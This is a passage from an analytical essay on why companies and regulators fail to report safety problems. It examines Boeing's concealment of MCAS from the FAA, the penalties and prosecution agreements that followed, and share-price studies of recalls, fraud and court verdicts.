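Protection from punishment had not made everyone willing to speak, either. The airport's controllers told the NTSB they felt comfortable using the FAA's voluntary programme, but some staff elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic division feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final, and described events that staff should have reported but had not. Protecting people who report their own mistakes does little for an employee who wants to criticise a manager's decision.

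The Army's system had collected even less. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that the Army's records showed no near misses around the airport. The brigade's pilots had not filed any hazard reports in the year before the crash, and they gave investigators no reason for this. The NTSB cited research in which pilots said they didn't report hazards because of the effort of filing, fear of consequences and the belief that nothing would change. The pilots and controllers who did report hazards at Reagan airport had good reason to believe that nothing would change.

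Confidentiality, which encourages people to report, also made the reports harder to use. Airlines share theirs through a programme that removes identifying details and releases only summaries to its members, and the Army did not take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such an event, and that it publish a database of close encounters based on a fixed definition of "close".

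## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing employees kept a crucial fact about the 737 MAX from the FAA staff who set pilot training, whereas before the Washington collision the FAA had the warnings and failed to act on them. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted the deception and agreed to pay or spend about $3.7 billion under two deals with prosecutors, but no court has convicted it.

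### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous model, the 737 NG, and changed how the aircraft handled. In a tight spiral turn at high speed, the nose tended to rise. Airliners do not normally fly this way, but the manoeuvre is part of the FAA's safety tests, and the agency could have refused to approve the aircraft because of this tendency. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

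In the original design, MCAS could act only in that turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. In 2016 Boeing extended the range down to 20%, which covered almost every speed the aircraft flew at, including those just after takeoff. The software also relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up. The sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, was wrong by 21 degrees, and the pilots countered the software more than 20 times before they lost control. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

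### What Boeing's technical pilots kept back

Two groups at the FAA had to approve the MAX. One decided whether it met safety standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need to switch from the older 737. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) lists what Boeing admitted about its dealings with the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

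In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, which was true at the time. When Boeing widened MCAS's speed range, it told the safety group but not the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally decided that 737 NG pilots could learn to fly the MAX from a computer course, without a simulator.

The chief technical pilot for the MAX led the Boeing team that was supposed to keep the training group informed, but he seems to have learned of the change by accident. On 15 November 2016, he was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.

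Both men knew from that day, and Boeing admitted that they then deliberately withheld what they knew. A week later the chief technical pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft, saying that the software acted outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The report the FAA published that July did not mention MCAS, and US airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

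The training group learned of the wider speed range only after the Lion Air crash. The colleague, who was by then chief technical pilot himself, told an FAA employee that he had not known about it either. Boeing's admissions do not determine whether the individuals committed a crime. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the earlier chief technical pilot of fraud charges based on much the same events.

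### What simulator training would have cost

Pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours on a tablet, anywhere in the world. Simulator training would have taken them off passenger flights and sent them to machines that cost millions of dollars each. Few of these machines existed, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in a 2020 report by its Democratic staff. Even in January 2020, Southwest Airlines had only three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots.

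In July 2014, more than two years before the FAA's decision, Boeing promised airlines in a press release that they would not need simulators. In a December 2011 contract, it had already agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also refund the training costs beyond ten hours.

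The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That figure seems to include the 34 aircraft Southwest had in 2019, 246 on firm order and 115 it had only an option to buy. Without the options, the sum falls to $280 million. The committee also assumed that a simulator requirement would have triggered the $1 million payments, although pilots might have been able to fly both models interchangeably once trained.

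Prosecutors used Boeing's own estimate that introducing simulator training would cost $243.6 million. In 2014, the chief technical pilot wrote that losing the computer-only rating would cost "tens of millions of dollars". By December 2017, after talking airlines out of simulator training, he was boasting that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money. None of these figures includes the sales Boeing might have lost to Airbus if the MAX had required more training, so Boeing's financial motive may have been stronger.

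### The penalty a manager could have expected

Suppose a Boeing manager knew in late 2016 that the training group had the wrong information. If the FAA found out before any accident, it might require simulator training after all, and Boeing would then have to pay the $243.6 million it had hoped to save, plus a fine.

The manager had little reason to expect a large fine. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations, including some tied to an accident in which a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, Insurance Journal reported. Earlier, Boeing had kept delivering aircraft after some employees knew that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when two angle sensors disagree, did not work on most of the fleet. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA. When the House committee reported in 2020, the FAA had not penalised Boeing for this.

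Applying the earlier inequality to several possible penalties gives the chance of discovery above which honesty would have been cheaper for Boeing:

| Penalty on discovery, besides the cost of training | Amount | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A civil fine like the one proposed in 2025 | $3.1 million | 99% |
| The criminal fine of 2021 | $243.6 million | 50% |
| The criminal fines of 2021 and 2025 together | $487.2 million | 33% |
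| Everything in the 2021 agreement | $2,513.6 million | 9% |

The 2021 fine equalled Boeing's estimated saving because federal sentencing guidelines took the gain from the crime as their starting point. They allowed a fine of up to twice that gain in this case. Polinsky and Shavell's rule instead requires a fine that rises as detection becomes less likely. If the chance of discovery was 20%, a fine of about $974 million, twice what Boeing eventually paid in fines, would have been needed to make silence no more profitable than honesty.

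### Which costs punished the deception

The 2021 agreement was worth $2.5 billion in total, but the fine was less than a tenth of that. Most of the rest compensated airlines and bereaved families. A second agreement, in 2025, added another fine, more compensation and compulsory spending on safety:

| Cost to Boeing | 2021 | 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | Deceiving the FAA |
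| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million | The crashes |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770 million | – | The grounding |
| Spending on compliance and safety | – | $455 million | Preventing further violations |
| Total | $2,513.6 million | $1,143.1 million | |

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the Ethiopian crash. The airlines' direct losses from the grounding, which Boeing agreed to cover, were more than seven times the 2021 fine. Boeing could subtract anything it had already paid the airlines, so some of the $2.5 billion settlement was money it had already spent. The settlement total excludes Boeing's own losses from aircraft it couldn't deliver, and any loss of trust, which researchers try to estimate from share prices.

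The grounding of the 737 MAX punished Boeing for deceiving the FAA only if honesty would have prevented the crashes. Otherwise, the aircraft would still have crashed twice in five months, regulators would presumably still have grounded it, and only the fines punished the deception. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a fully informed FAA would have required training that would have saved both aircraft. Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge in charge of the criminal case, ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's crime had directly harmed the families. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, also attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

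The evidence on training is less clear than these rulings suggest. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. This worked and they landed safely, even though Boeing's manuals did not mention MCAS. But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Better training would probably have made the crashes less likely, but the design would still have been dangerous. Some of the cost of the crashes was therefore due to the deception, though nobody can say how much.

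Civil courts have added to the compensation. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reported a $29 million award in August 2026 to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight. The two Justice Department funds together average $2.7 million per victim. Insurers may bear some of Boeing's liability, since Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* describes an arbitration over Boeing's insurance coverage for that crash, but Boeing agreed not to seek reimbursement for the criminal fines.

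In a pending lawsuit, subsidiaries of Norwegian Air claim that Boeing overstated the aircraft's safety to persuade them to buy it, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. A buyer can bring a claim like this without a crash, but still has to find out that the manufacturer misled it.

### From a deferred prosecution to none

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with it. Boeing received no credit for self-reporting, and only partial credit for cooperation because it had frustrated the investigation for the first six months. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, reasoning that only two employees had deceived the FAA, that senior managers had not helped them, and that others at Boeing had told the FAA's safety group about the change.

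The Justice Department did not consult the victims' families about the deal. In February 2020 it had told a representative of some of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, a mistake it later blamed on internal miscommunication. O'Connor found that the Department's failure to consult the families broke a federal law on victims' rights, but decided in February 2023 that he could not offer them a remedy.

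On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, the panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor (JURIST, *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case*, 2024). O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of its terms for the monitor.

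The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea after President Trump took office. Under the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May, Boeing accepted costs of $1.1 billion and again admitted the facts. It had to hire a compliance consultant rather than accept a monitor. If Boeing broke this agreement too, prosecutors could bring the charge back.

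The Department's reasons were that Boeing had improved its compliance programme, the FAA had supervised it more closely since January 2024, and the families would receive more money. It also argued that a trial might end in an acquittal and no further punishment. It said the families of 110 victims supported settling the case or did not oppose it. *Boeing won’t face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reported that nearly 100 families objected. One mother, whose daughter died in Ethiopia, asked O'Connor not to let Boeing "buy its freedom".

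The families wanted an independent monitor, and thought the risk of acquittal was an excuse because Boeing had already confessed. O'Connor agreed on both points. He wrote that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. But he dismissed the case on 6 November 2025 because, FlightGlobal reported, he believed he had no power to refuse merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

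The chief technical pilot's acquittal gives the Department's argument some support, since it showed that a jury might not convict. But the case against the company was much stronger, because Boeing had agreed in 2021 that if it broke the deal, prosecutors could use its admissions at trial and it would not dispute them.

By the Department's calculation, a conviction would not have increased the fine, because the two fines together came to the statutory cap of $487.2 million. A trial could still have given the families a public hearing of the evidence, a conviction and perhaps a monitor. The families challenged the calculation of the fine, but the appeals court said they should have raised this objection to the new agreement instead of the old one.

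On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenges to both agreements. It held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to set aside. It found that the Department had met its duty to consult the families about the 2025 agreement by holding a video call with them in May 2025. The court also said it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest.

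Cassell called the ruling a "bait-and-switch" because the same court had told the families in 2023 that it was too early for a remedy over the 2021 agreement, and now said it was too late. He also complained that prosecutors had signed a binding deal before asking O'Connor to dismiss the case, so the families' objections could no longer affect it. The court replied that prosecutors had never promised to wait. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reported the families' argument that the ruling gave companies a "mootness" loophole. Their concern is understandable, because on the court's reasoning a company can end a challenge to a secretly negotiated deal by breaking the deal.

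According to the US Department of Justice's case chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court refused a rehearing on 22 May 2026 and issued an amended opinion, and its decision took effect on 18 June. Ryan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, that the families would soon receive equal shares of the second fund, about $1.3 million for each victim.

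After Boeing broke its first agreement with prosecutors, the second cost it another $1.1 billion, but it still avoided a conviction. Another large company may reasonably conclude that it can settle a similar case with money, even after breaking an earlier agreement.

### Why a company with so much to lose deceived the FAA

Boeing's two agreements with prosecutors came to about 15 times what it had hoped to save on training, not counting its losses from the grounding. If it had weighed those costs properly, it would surely have told the training group about MCAS.

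The technical pilots, however, had their own jobs to protect. In 2014 the chief technical pilot wrote that if Boeing lost the computer-only rating, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". In September 2016 Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the training. Two months later the chief technical pilot discovered a fact that could undo that work. Telling the FAA would have hurt him at once, while the harm from staying silent would fall mainly on Boeing and the aircraft's passengers. He left for an airline job in July 2018, three months before the first crash, much like the executive in the earlier example who expected to change employers before anyone found out.

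Even so, the deception was not the work of two rogue employees. Their superiors had made avoiding simulator training a goal of the whole programme and had promised it to customers. In June 2013, long before the technical pilots withheld anything, someone at Boeing warned in an email that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". But the programme's two most senior managers told the House committee's staff that they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract, and one said he had never really worried about needing more than computer training. Boeing had also told the FAA's safety group about the wider speed range, which it would hardly have done if the company had planned to hide it. As Coffee observed of companies generally, senior managers can set a target and leave their staff to find a way of meeting it.

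Boeing's staff may also have thought a crash so unlikely that its cost hardly mattered. They assumed that pilots would react quickly if MCAS went wrong, and did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. Even after the Lion Air crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety called it a "one off" and blamed the pilots. If two crashes and a long grounding would cost Boeing $20 billion, silence would still look cheaper to a manager who put the chance of this below about 1.2%. It is easy to make the mistake of estimating the risk that low for a new version of a familiar airliner, and doubling the fine would do little to change that manager's mind.

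Some people at Boeing had reason to think MCAS was dangerous. The test pilot had responded slowly in 2012, and in 2016 a Boeing engineer raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, the two problems behind both crashes. His colleagues dismissed these concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly. The technical pilots, who knew what the training group had been told, may never have heard about the concerns and so may not have known how dangerous the software was.

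The FAA made the deception easy by relying on what Boeing told it. The engineer who raised those concerns was one of many Boeing employees authorised to check designs for the FAA, but he did not report the concerns to the agency. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, which also audited NHTSA, found that such employees were not independent enough and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Congress had already passed a law to reform aircraft certification in December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

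In May 2015 the training group's manager disagreed with Boeing's plan to avoid simulators and listed six systems on the MAX that might require more training. MCAS was not among them, because Boeing had described it as acting only in a rare manoeuvre. The group eventually accepted Boeing's answers on the six systems, but it could not question the change to MCAS because it did not know Boeing had made one.

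Of these explanations, the technical pilots' own incentives best account for their decision to stay silent, because the pilots had those incentives however likely they thought a crash was. The silence worked because the FAA relied on Boeing, which was probably the easiest problem to fix. The agency's safety group already knew about the wider speed range. If the safety and training groups had routinely shared information, the technical pilots would have expected the training group to find out, and staying silent would have saved Boeing no money.

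## Studies of many companies: fines, inspections and lost reputation

The trust Boeing lost is much harder to measure than its fines, because nobody can observe what the company would have been worth if its technical pilots had told the FAA about MCAS. Researchers try to get round this problem by studying many companies at once. Some use share prices to estimate how much a recall, crash or court verdict costs a company's owners. Others count violations to see whether companies break the law less often when governments inspect or fine them.

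Most of this research measures safety or law-breaking. Few studies measure truthful reporting, because it is hard to count what a company has hidden.

### How share prices show the cost of bad news

A company's share price depends on the profits that investors expect it to make. When unexpected bad news arrives, the price should fall at once by roughly what investors think the news will cost. An event study estimates that cost by comparing the share's movement when the news breaks with its normal movement:

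abnormal return = actual return − normal return

For example, if a carmaker's shares usually gain 0.07% a day but lose 0.25% on the day it announces a recall, the abnormal return is −0.32%. For a company worth $4.2 billion, that is a loss of about $13 million.

The simplest estimate of the normal return is the share's average daily return over the previous several months. A more careful estimate also allows for the stock market as a whole:

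normal return = α + β × market return

Researchers calculate α and β from the share's past movements. If β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%, the share would normally fall by about 1.2%, so only any fall beyond that counts as a response to the news.

Share prices move for many reasons, so one company's price change on one day proves very little. Averaging over dozens of recalls or crashes removes much of this noise. Researchers also have to know when investors first heard the news, because if rumours spread weeks before the announcement, the price will already have fallen.

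The abnormal return gives the total loss. To estimate the reputational penalty, researchers subtract the costs they can identify, such as repairs, fines and damages, and treat the rest as lost business. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, does this for companies caught falsifying their accounts, which lost 38% of their market value on average. For a company worth $1 billion, the loss would divide up as follows:

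| Part of the loss | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investors learn the company's true finances | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Expected fines and settlements | 8.8% | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |

This is one of the few studies that measure the cost of untruthful reporting, although these companies lied to investors about money rather than to a regulator about safety. The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting the other two amounts, so it includes any cost the researchers missed and any error in those amounts.

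### Whether investors punish carmakers for recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, concluded that a carmaker's shareholders lose far more from a recall than the repairs cost. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, cite the 1985 estimate of the fall in market value as nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall, while Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, cites it as twelve times. At either figure, investors seemed to punish defects heavily enough that carmakers would have good reason to avoid them even if regulators did little.

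Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, disputed this. They collected major American recalls from eight years between 1967 and 1983, using a size threshold for each manufacturer that ranged from 2,000 cars for American Motors to 50,000 for GM. They found 147 such recalls and kept the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed in the previous year.

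On average, the carmaker's shares did 0.32% worse than normal on the day before the newspaper reported the recall, and did so again on the day of the report. But on the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards they did 1.11% better than normal in total, more than the two earlier losses combined. Over the whole period from three days before the report to seven days after it, the shares lost about 0.24% relative to normal, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary movements.

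Investors may have overreacted at first, but they had no obvious reason to change their minds on the sixth day, and Bromiley and Marcus allowed that the rebound might be an anomaly. They also measured normal returns by the simpler method, which ignores the rest of the market, so a general rise in share prices over those days could account for some of it. The two studies found similar initial falls, with a loss of 0.81% from the day before the announcement to the day after in Jarrell and Peltzman's study and 0.64% over two days in the later one. The researchers disagree mainly about whether the loss lasted and whether it was large enough to deter anyone.

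The response also varied with how strictly the government enforced the law:

| Period | Average abnormal return per day, over two days | Regulation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–68 | +0.49% | NHTSA did not yet exist |
| 1972–73 | −0.19% | Carmakers did not yet have to pay for all recall repairs |
| 1977–78 | −0.73% | NHTSA enforced the recall law vigorously |
| 1982–83 | −0.50% | Critics accused NHTSA of failing to enforce the law |

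Only the loss in 1977–78 was statistically significant, and within that period only Chrysler and Ford had significant losses. Chrysler was close to bankruptcy, so investors had more reason to worry about any new expense. Ford was facing a scandal over the fuel tank of its Pinto, a small car. Bromiley and Marcus concluded that investors punish recalls only in special conditions. That conclusion is a little too strong, because each period contained only 16 to 28 recalls, so the study could easily have missed a real loss. The loss in 1982–83 was not significant, but it was two-thirds as large as the one in 1977–78.

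Their other objection was that managers may not notice the market's response. Shares rose on about 40% of the recall announcements, and on 64% of those days the *Wall Street Journal* carried another story about the same company. A manager who saw only a handful of recalls could conclude that investors didn't care. A financial officer at Ford reportedly thought the market unreliable because the company's shares had fallen on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto case and risen after it announced a quarterly loss. One officer's opinion is weak evidence, but the general point is sound, because a penalty deters managers only if they expect it.

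Peltzman later gave a different reason why investors' losses exceed the cost of repairs. In a comment on Garber and Adams's *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1998), he argued that every safety scandal has a small chance of ruining the company, so the share price falls by more than most scandals end up costing. His example was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker, A. H. Robins, withdrew over health risks. Jarrell and Peltzman had the company's own figures for almost a decade of recall costs, which suggested that investors had overreacted badly. Soon after they published, a mass lawsuit drove Robins into bankruptcy, and investors turned out to have underestimated the cost.

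If Peltzman is right, much of the fall in share price counted as lost reputation in event studies may reflect the expected cost of future lawsuits. Shareholders would still lose money, but the loss would depend on the courts rather than on customers' trust.

### Whether selling a defective car would have paid

Bromiley and Marcus also asked whether a carmaker could make money by selling 1.5 million cars with a safety defect, using figures from the Pinto. Their formula follows Becker's model of crime:

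G = I − P × C

G is the expected gain, I is the extra income from selling the car with its defect, P is the chance of a recall, and C is what the recall costs the company. They estimated the extra income first, in 1981 dollars:

| Source of income or loss | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not correcting the fuel tank, at $11 to $23 a car | $16.5 million | $34.5 million |
| Profit from launching the car five to eight months sooner | $12.4 million | $20.1 million |
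| Lawsuits | −$23.6 million | −$33.6 million |
| Extra income, I | $5.3 million | $21.0 million |

Even counting lawsuits over the 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries that NHTSA had linked to the car, the defect would have been profitable for the company without a recall.

They then estimated the cost of the recall in several ways. One was to add up its direct costs, such as parts, labour and lost sales. The others multiplied Ford's market value, about $4.2 billion, by an abnormal return from their event study. Dividing I by C gives the chance of a recall above which the defective car loses money:

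| How they measured the cost of a recall | Cost | Break-even chance, low income | Break-even chance, high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $33.8 million to $150.8 million | 16% | 14% |
| Share price over two days, all recalls | $27 million | 20% | 79% |
| Share price over two days, 1977–78 | $61 million | 9% | 34% |
| Share price over two days, 1982–83 | $42 million | 13% | 50% |
| Share price over 21 days, all recalls | $8 million | 63% | None |

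"None" means the car would be profitable even if the company were certain to recall it. The last row depends on the strange rebound, so it deserves the least weight.

The direct-cost row looks precise only because Bromiley and Marcus paired the low income with the low cost and the high income with the high cost, though nothing requires that pairing. With the low income and the high cost, the break-even chance is about 4%, and with the high income and the low cost it is 62%. Most of this range comes from lost sales, which they estimate at between $1 million and $98 million. The high estimate also includes $9.5 million for the time that owners spend getting their cars repaired, which is a loss to the owners, not the carmaker.

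The calculation is about whether a carmaker should make a dangerous car. A company that has already sold such cars faces a similar choice about whether to report the danger, and in both cases the answer depends heavily on P.

### How much misconduct comes to light

Estimates of P are poor. Bromiley and Marcus cite figures from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, showing that NHTSA asked for 29 recalls of American cars, vans and light trucks between 1981 and 1987. Only seven of these requests led to any recall, and only one of those recalls covered every vehicle NHTSA had asked for. Bromiley and Marcus thought the chance that a risky design would end in a major recall was well below these rates, perhaps below 10%, because most risky designs never prompt a request from NHTSA.

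However, a typical dangerous car may have been more likely to be recalled than these requests suggest. Marcus and Bromiley noted that manufacturers themselves had started more than 84% of recalls, so NHTSA's formal requests probably concerned unusually stubborn companies or doubtful defects.

Data on corporate crime as a whole are even scarcer. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) point out in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that the United States has no national database of corporate offences and no equivalent of the household surveys that ask people about crimes they never reported to the police. Unlike burglary victims, people harmed by corporate crime may not know that a crime took place. A driver injured by a hidden defect, for example, may blame the road. The best-known figure, cited by Admati and colleagues, is that only about a third of frauds at large listed companies ever come to light.

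The regulator still has to act after outsiders discover a defect, as Honda's case showed. If outsiders discover a third of hidden defects and NHTSA obtains a recall in 7 out of 29 of those cases, the chance that a company has to recall the cars is about 8%, below every break-even chance in the last table. The discovery and recall rates come from different kinds of misconduct, so 8% is only an illustration.

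### When punishing a recall punishes honesty

A large fall in share price after a recall can discourage companies from reporting defects truthfully. A company that reports a defect has to announce a recall, so the loss in its share value is part of the cost of being honest.

If Jarrell and Peltzman's multiple is seven, announcing the $100 million recall costs shareholders of the carmaker in the first section $700 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, the fine and the extra lost business for concealment would have to total $2.8 billion to make reporting worthwhile, compared with $400 million if investors counted only the repairs. If the loss soon disappears, as Bromiley and Marcus found, investors give carmakers less reason to make cars safer, but also less reason to hide defects.

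Neither of these recall studies separates the penalty for hiding a defect from the penalty for having one. Both would average GM's delayed recall together with prompt ones.

In Jovanovic's model, buyers cannot see how careful a manufacturer is, so they judge it by the time since its last defect. A recall lowers the price the manufacturer can charge, and the price recovers slowly as its record improves. A manufacturer with a long clean record also takes more care, because it has more to lose. Jovanovic estimates that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of companies making transport equipment between 1978 and 2007, which still left them far less careful than they should have been. The estimate depends partly on Jarrell and Peltzman's multiple, so it is no more reliable than that figure.

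Jovanovic proposes taxing each recall at about 60% of an average company's value and paying a steady subsidy for production. In the model, this leads companies to take the right amount of care, because every defect becomes public. Real companies can hide defects for years, as GM did, and a tax of more than half their value would give them an overwhelming reason to do so. A safer policy would charge companies for delaying a recall and leave the recall itself untaxed.

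Some evidence suggests that recalls improve safety without such a tax. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. They found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. The fall in injuries is stronger evidence than the fall in recalls, since a company can also have fewer recalls by reporting fewer defects. Still, companies often do better after an unusually bad year, even if they have learned nothing.

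### Cheated customers and injured strangers

Karpoff, whose work on falsified accounts appears above, is associated with the general rule that a company's reputation suffers badly when it cheats its customers or investors, but very little when it harms outsiders. People who trade with a company will ask for better terms, or go elsewhere, if they learn that it cheats people like them, but they have much less reason to do so if the victims were outsiders.

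Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested this on financial firms in the United Kingdom. British enforcement suits an event study because the regulator makes only one public announcement, which includes the full penalty. In the United States, news of an investigation, the charges and the settlement may come out months apart, so it is hard to tell which news caused which fall in the share price.

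They found that the firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines. In a column for VoxEU, they explained that firms suffered these losses only when the misconduct had directly affected customers, suppliers or investors. When the victims had no connection with the firm, investors did not expect it to lose business. The study measures financial law-breaking, so it supports Karpoff's rule but does not show that the rule also applies to safety. The multiple can also mislead, because nine times a small fine may still be a small sum.

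Plane crashes are a closer test of Karpoff's rule, since most of the victims are the airline's own customers. According to Peltzman's comment on Garber and Adams, research by Mitchell and Maloney found that share prices fell sharply around the dates of airline accidents and that other costs could not explain the falls. This fits the rule, although some of the fall may again be an allowance for later costs. An airline cannot hide a crash, so these losses give it a reason to fly safely but no direct reason to report a near miss.

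Karpoff's rule predicts that a manufacturer will suffer if its cars stall on the motorway, because the drivers are its customers. Yet GM's American sales rose in the year of the ignition switch scandal. Sales are a crude measure, but the rise suggests that harming customers is not always enough to hurt the manufacturer. Customers also have to learn about the harm and think it is relevant to the next car they buy.

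The woman dragged by a Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, was not a customer. If Karpoff's rule holds for safety, passengers would have had little reason to stop using the service because of what happened to her, and Cruise's heaviest loss did come from a regulator, which suspended its permit. For products that mainly endanger bystanders, fines and suspensions would have to provide most of the pressure to be honest.

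Even where reputation matters, it often depends on the law. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a law and finance site at Columbia University, argues that lawsuits and investigations supply much of the information the public uses to judge a company. They reveal what senior managers knew about a problem, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped it. In GM's case, the change to the ignition switch came out because a bereaved family sued, and much of what the public knows about the final 20 months comes from facts that GM admitted to prosecutors.

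A regulator that rarely investigates therefore weakens the reputational penalty as well as the threat of a fine. Bromiley and Marcus's table of recalls is consistent with this, since carmakers' shares fell most when NHTSA was strictest.

### Court verdicts that left share prices unchanged

If lawsuits inform the public, a jury's decision that a car is defective should hurt its maker. Garber and Adams looked for this effect in verdicts from 1985 to 1996 in cases where someone had been injured. They compared each carmaker's share price with its normal relationship to the market, over the two trading days that began with the verdict:

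| Result of the trial | Verdicts | Average abnormal return | Average change in market value, 1996 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker lost | 64 | +0.10% | +$25 million |
| Carmaker won | 116 | −0.23% | −$48 million |

Investors seem to have hardly reacted to either defeats or victories. On average, shares rose slightly after a defeat and fell slightly after a victory, the opposite of what one would expect, but both changes were tiny compared with the ordinary variation of more than $500 million. Allowing an extra day or two for a reaction made no difference.

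Buyers did not react much either. Garber and Adams studied 61 verdicts and found that a model's sales in the month after a defeat in court were about 2% lower than they had forecast. Their best forecasting method was typically wrong by about 12%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also could not observe the prices buyers paid, and a carmaker might have kept its sales up with discounts.

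The response was weak partly because most verdicts were small. The average award was about $13 million, a trivial amount for GM or Ford, and judges or appeal courts could still reduce it. Three of the four awards above $50 million came with large falls in the share price, but the largest came with a rise. Shares also seemed to do worse when the company had already warned investors of similar lawsuits. One defeat can raise the cost of settling dozens of other cases, which might explain this pattern, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

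Daniel Rubinfeld, who commented on the study alongside Peltzman, warned against concluding that lawsuits fail to deter. By the time a jury decides, investors have often known about the defect for years, and the share price may already include the expected cost. Carmakers also have most reason to settle the cases that would reveal something damaging, so those that go to trial may be the least informative. GM settled with the Melton family, for example, so that case never produced a verdict. The study therefore shows that verdicts give investors little new information, but not that companies can ignore liability.

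Garber and Adams thought that managers might fear lawsuits too much, because people tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily remember, and a carmaker's executives will remember the few cases that ended in a huge award. Bromiley and Marcus had also drawn on the psychology of judgement but reached the opposite conclusion, that managers who see only a few recalls at a time will underestimate how much investors punish them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither study measured what carmakers' managers believed.

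Fear of lawsuits can also make engineers less candid within their own company. Garber and Adams cite a Chrysler vice president who said that the threat of litigation discouraged engineers from criticising current and past designs candidly, because a lawyer might later quote them out of context. According to the vice president, it also made them slow to improve a design, because a jury might take the improvement as proof that the old one was defective. A lawyer at another carmaker told one of the researchers that engineers there had the same worry, even though most states do not allow that kind of evidence. Carmakers have an interest in complaining about lawsuits, but this complaint matches Arlen's argument that liability can discourage a company from creating records of its own failures, which could also leave it with less to report to regulators.

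### Inspections, fines and combinations of both

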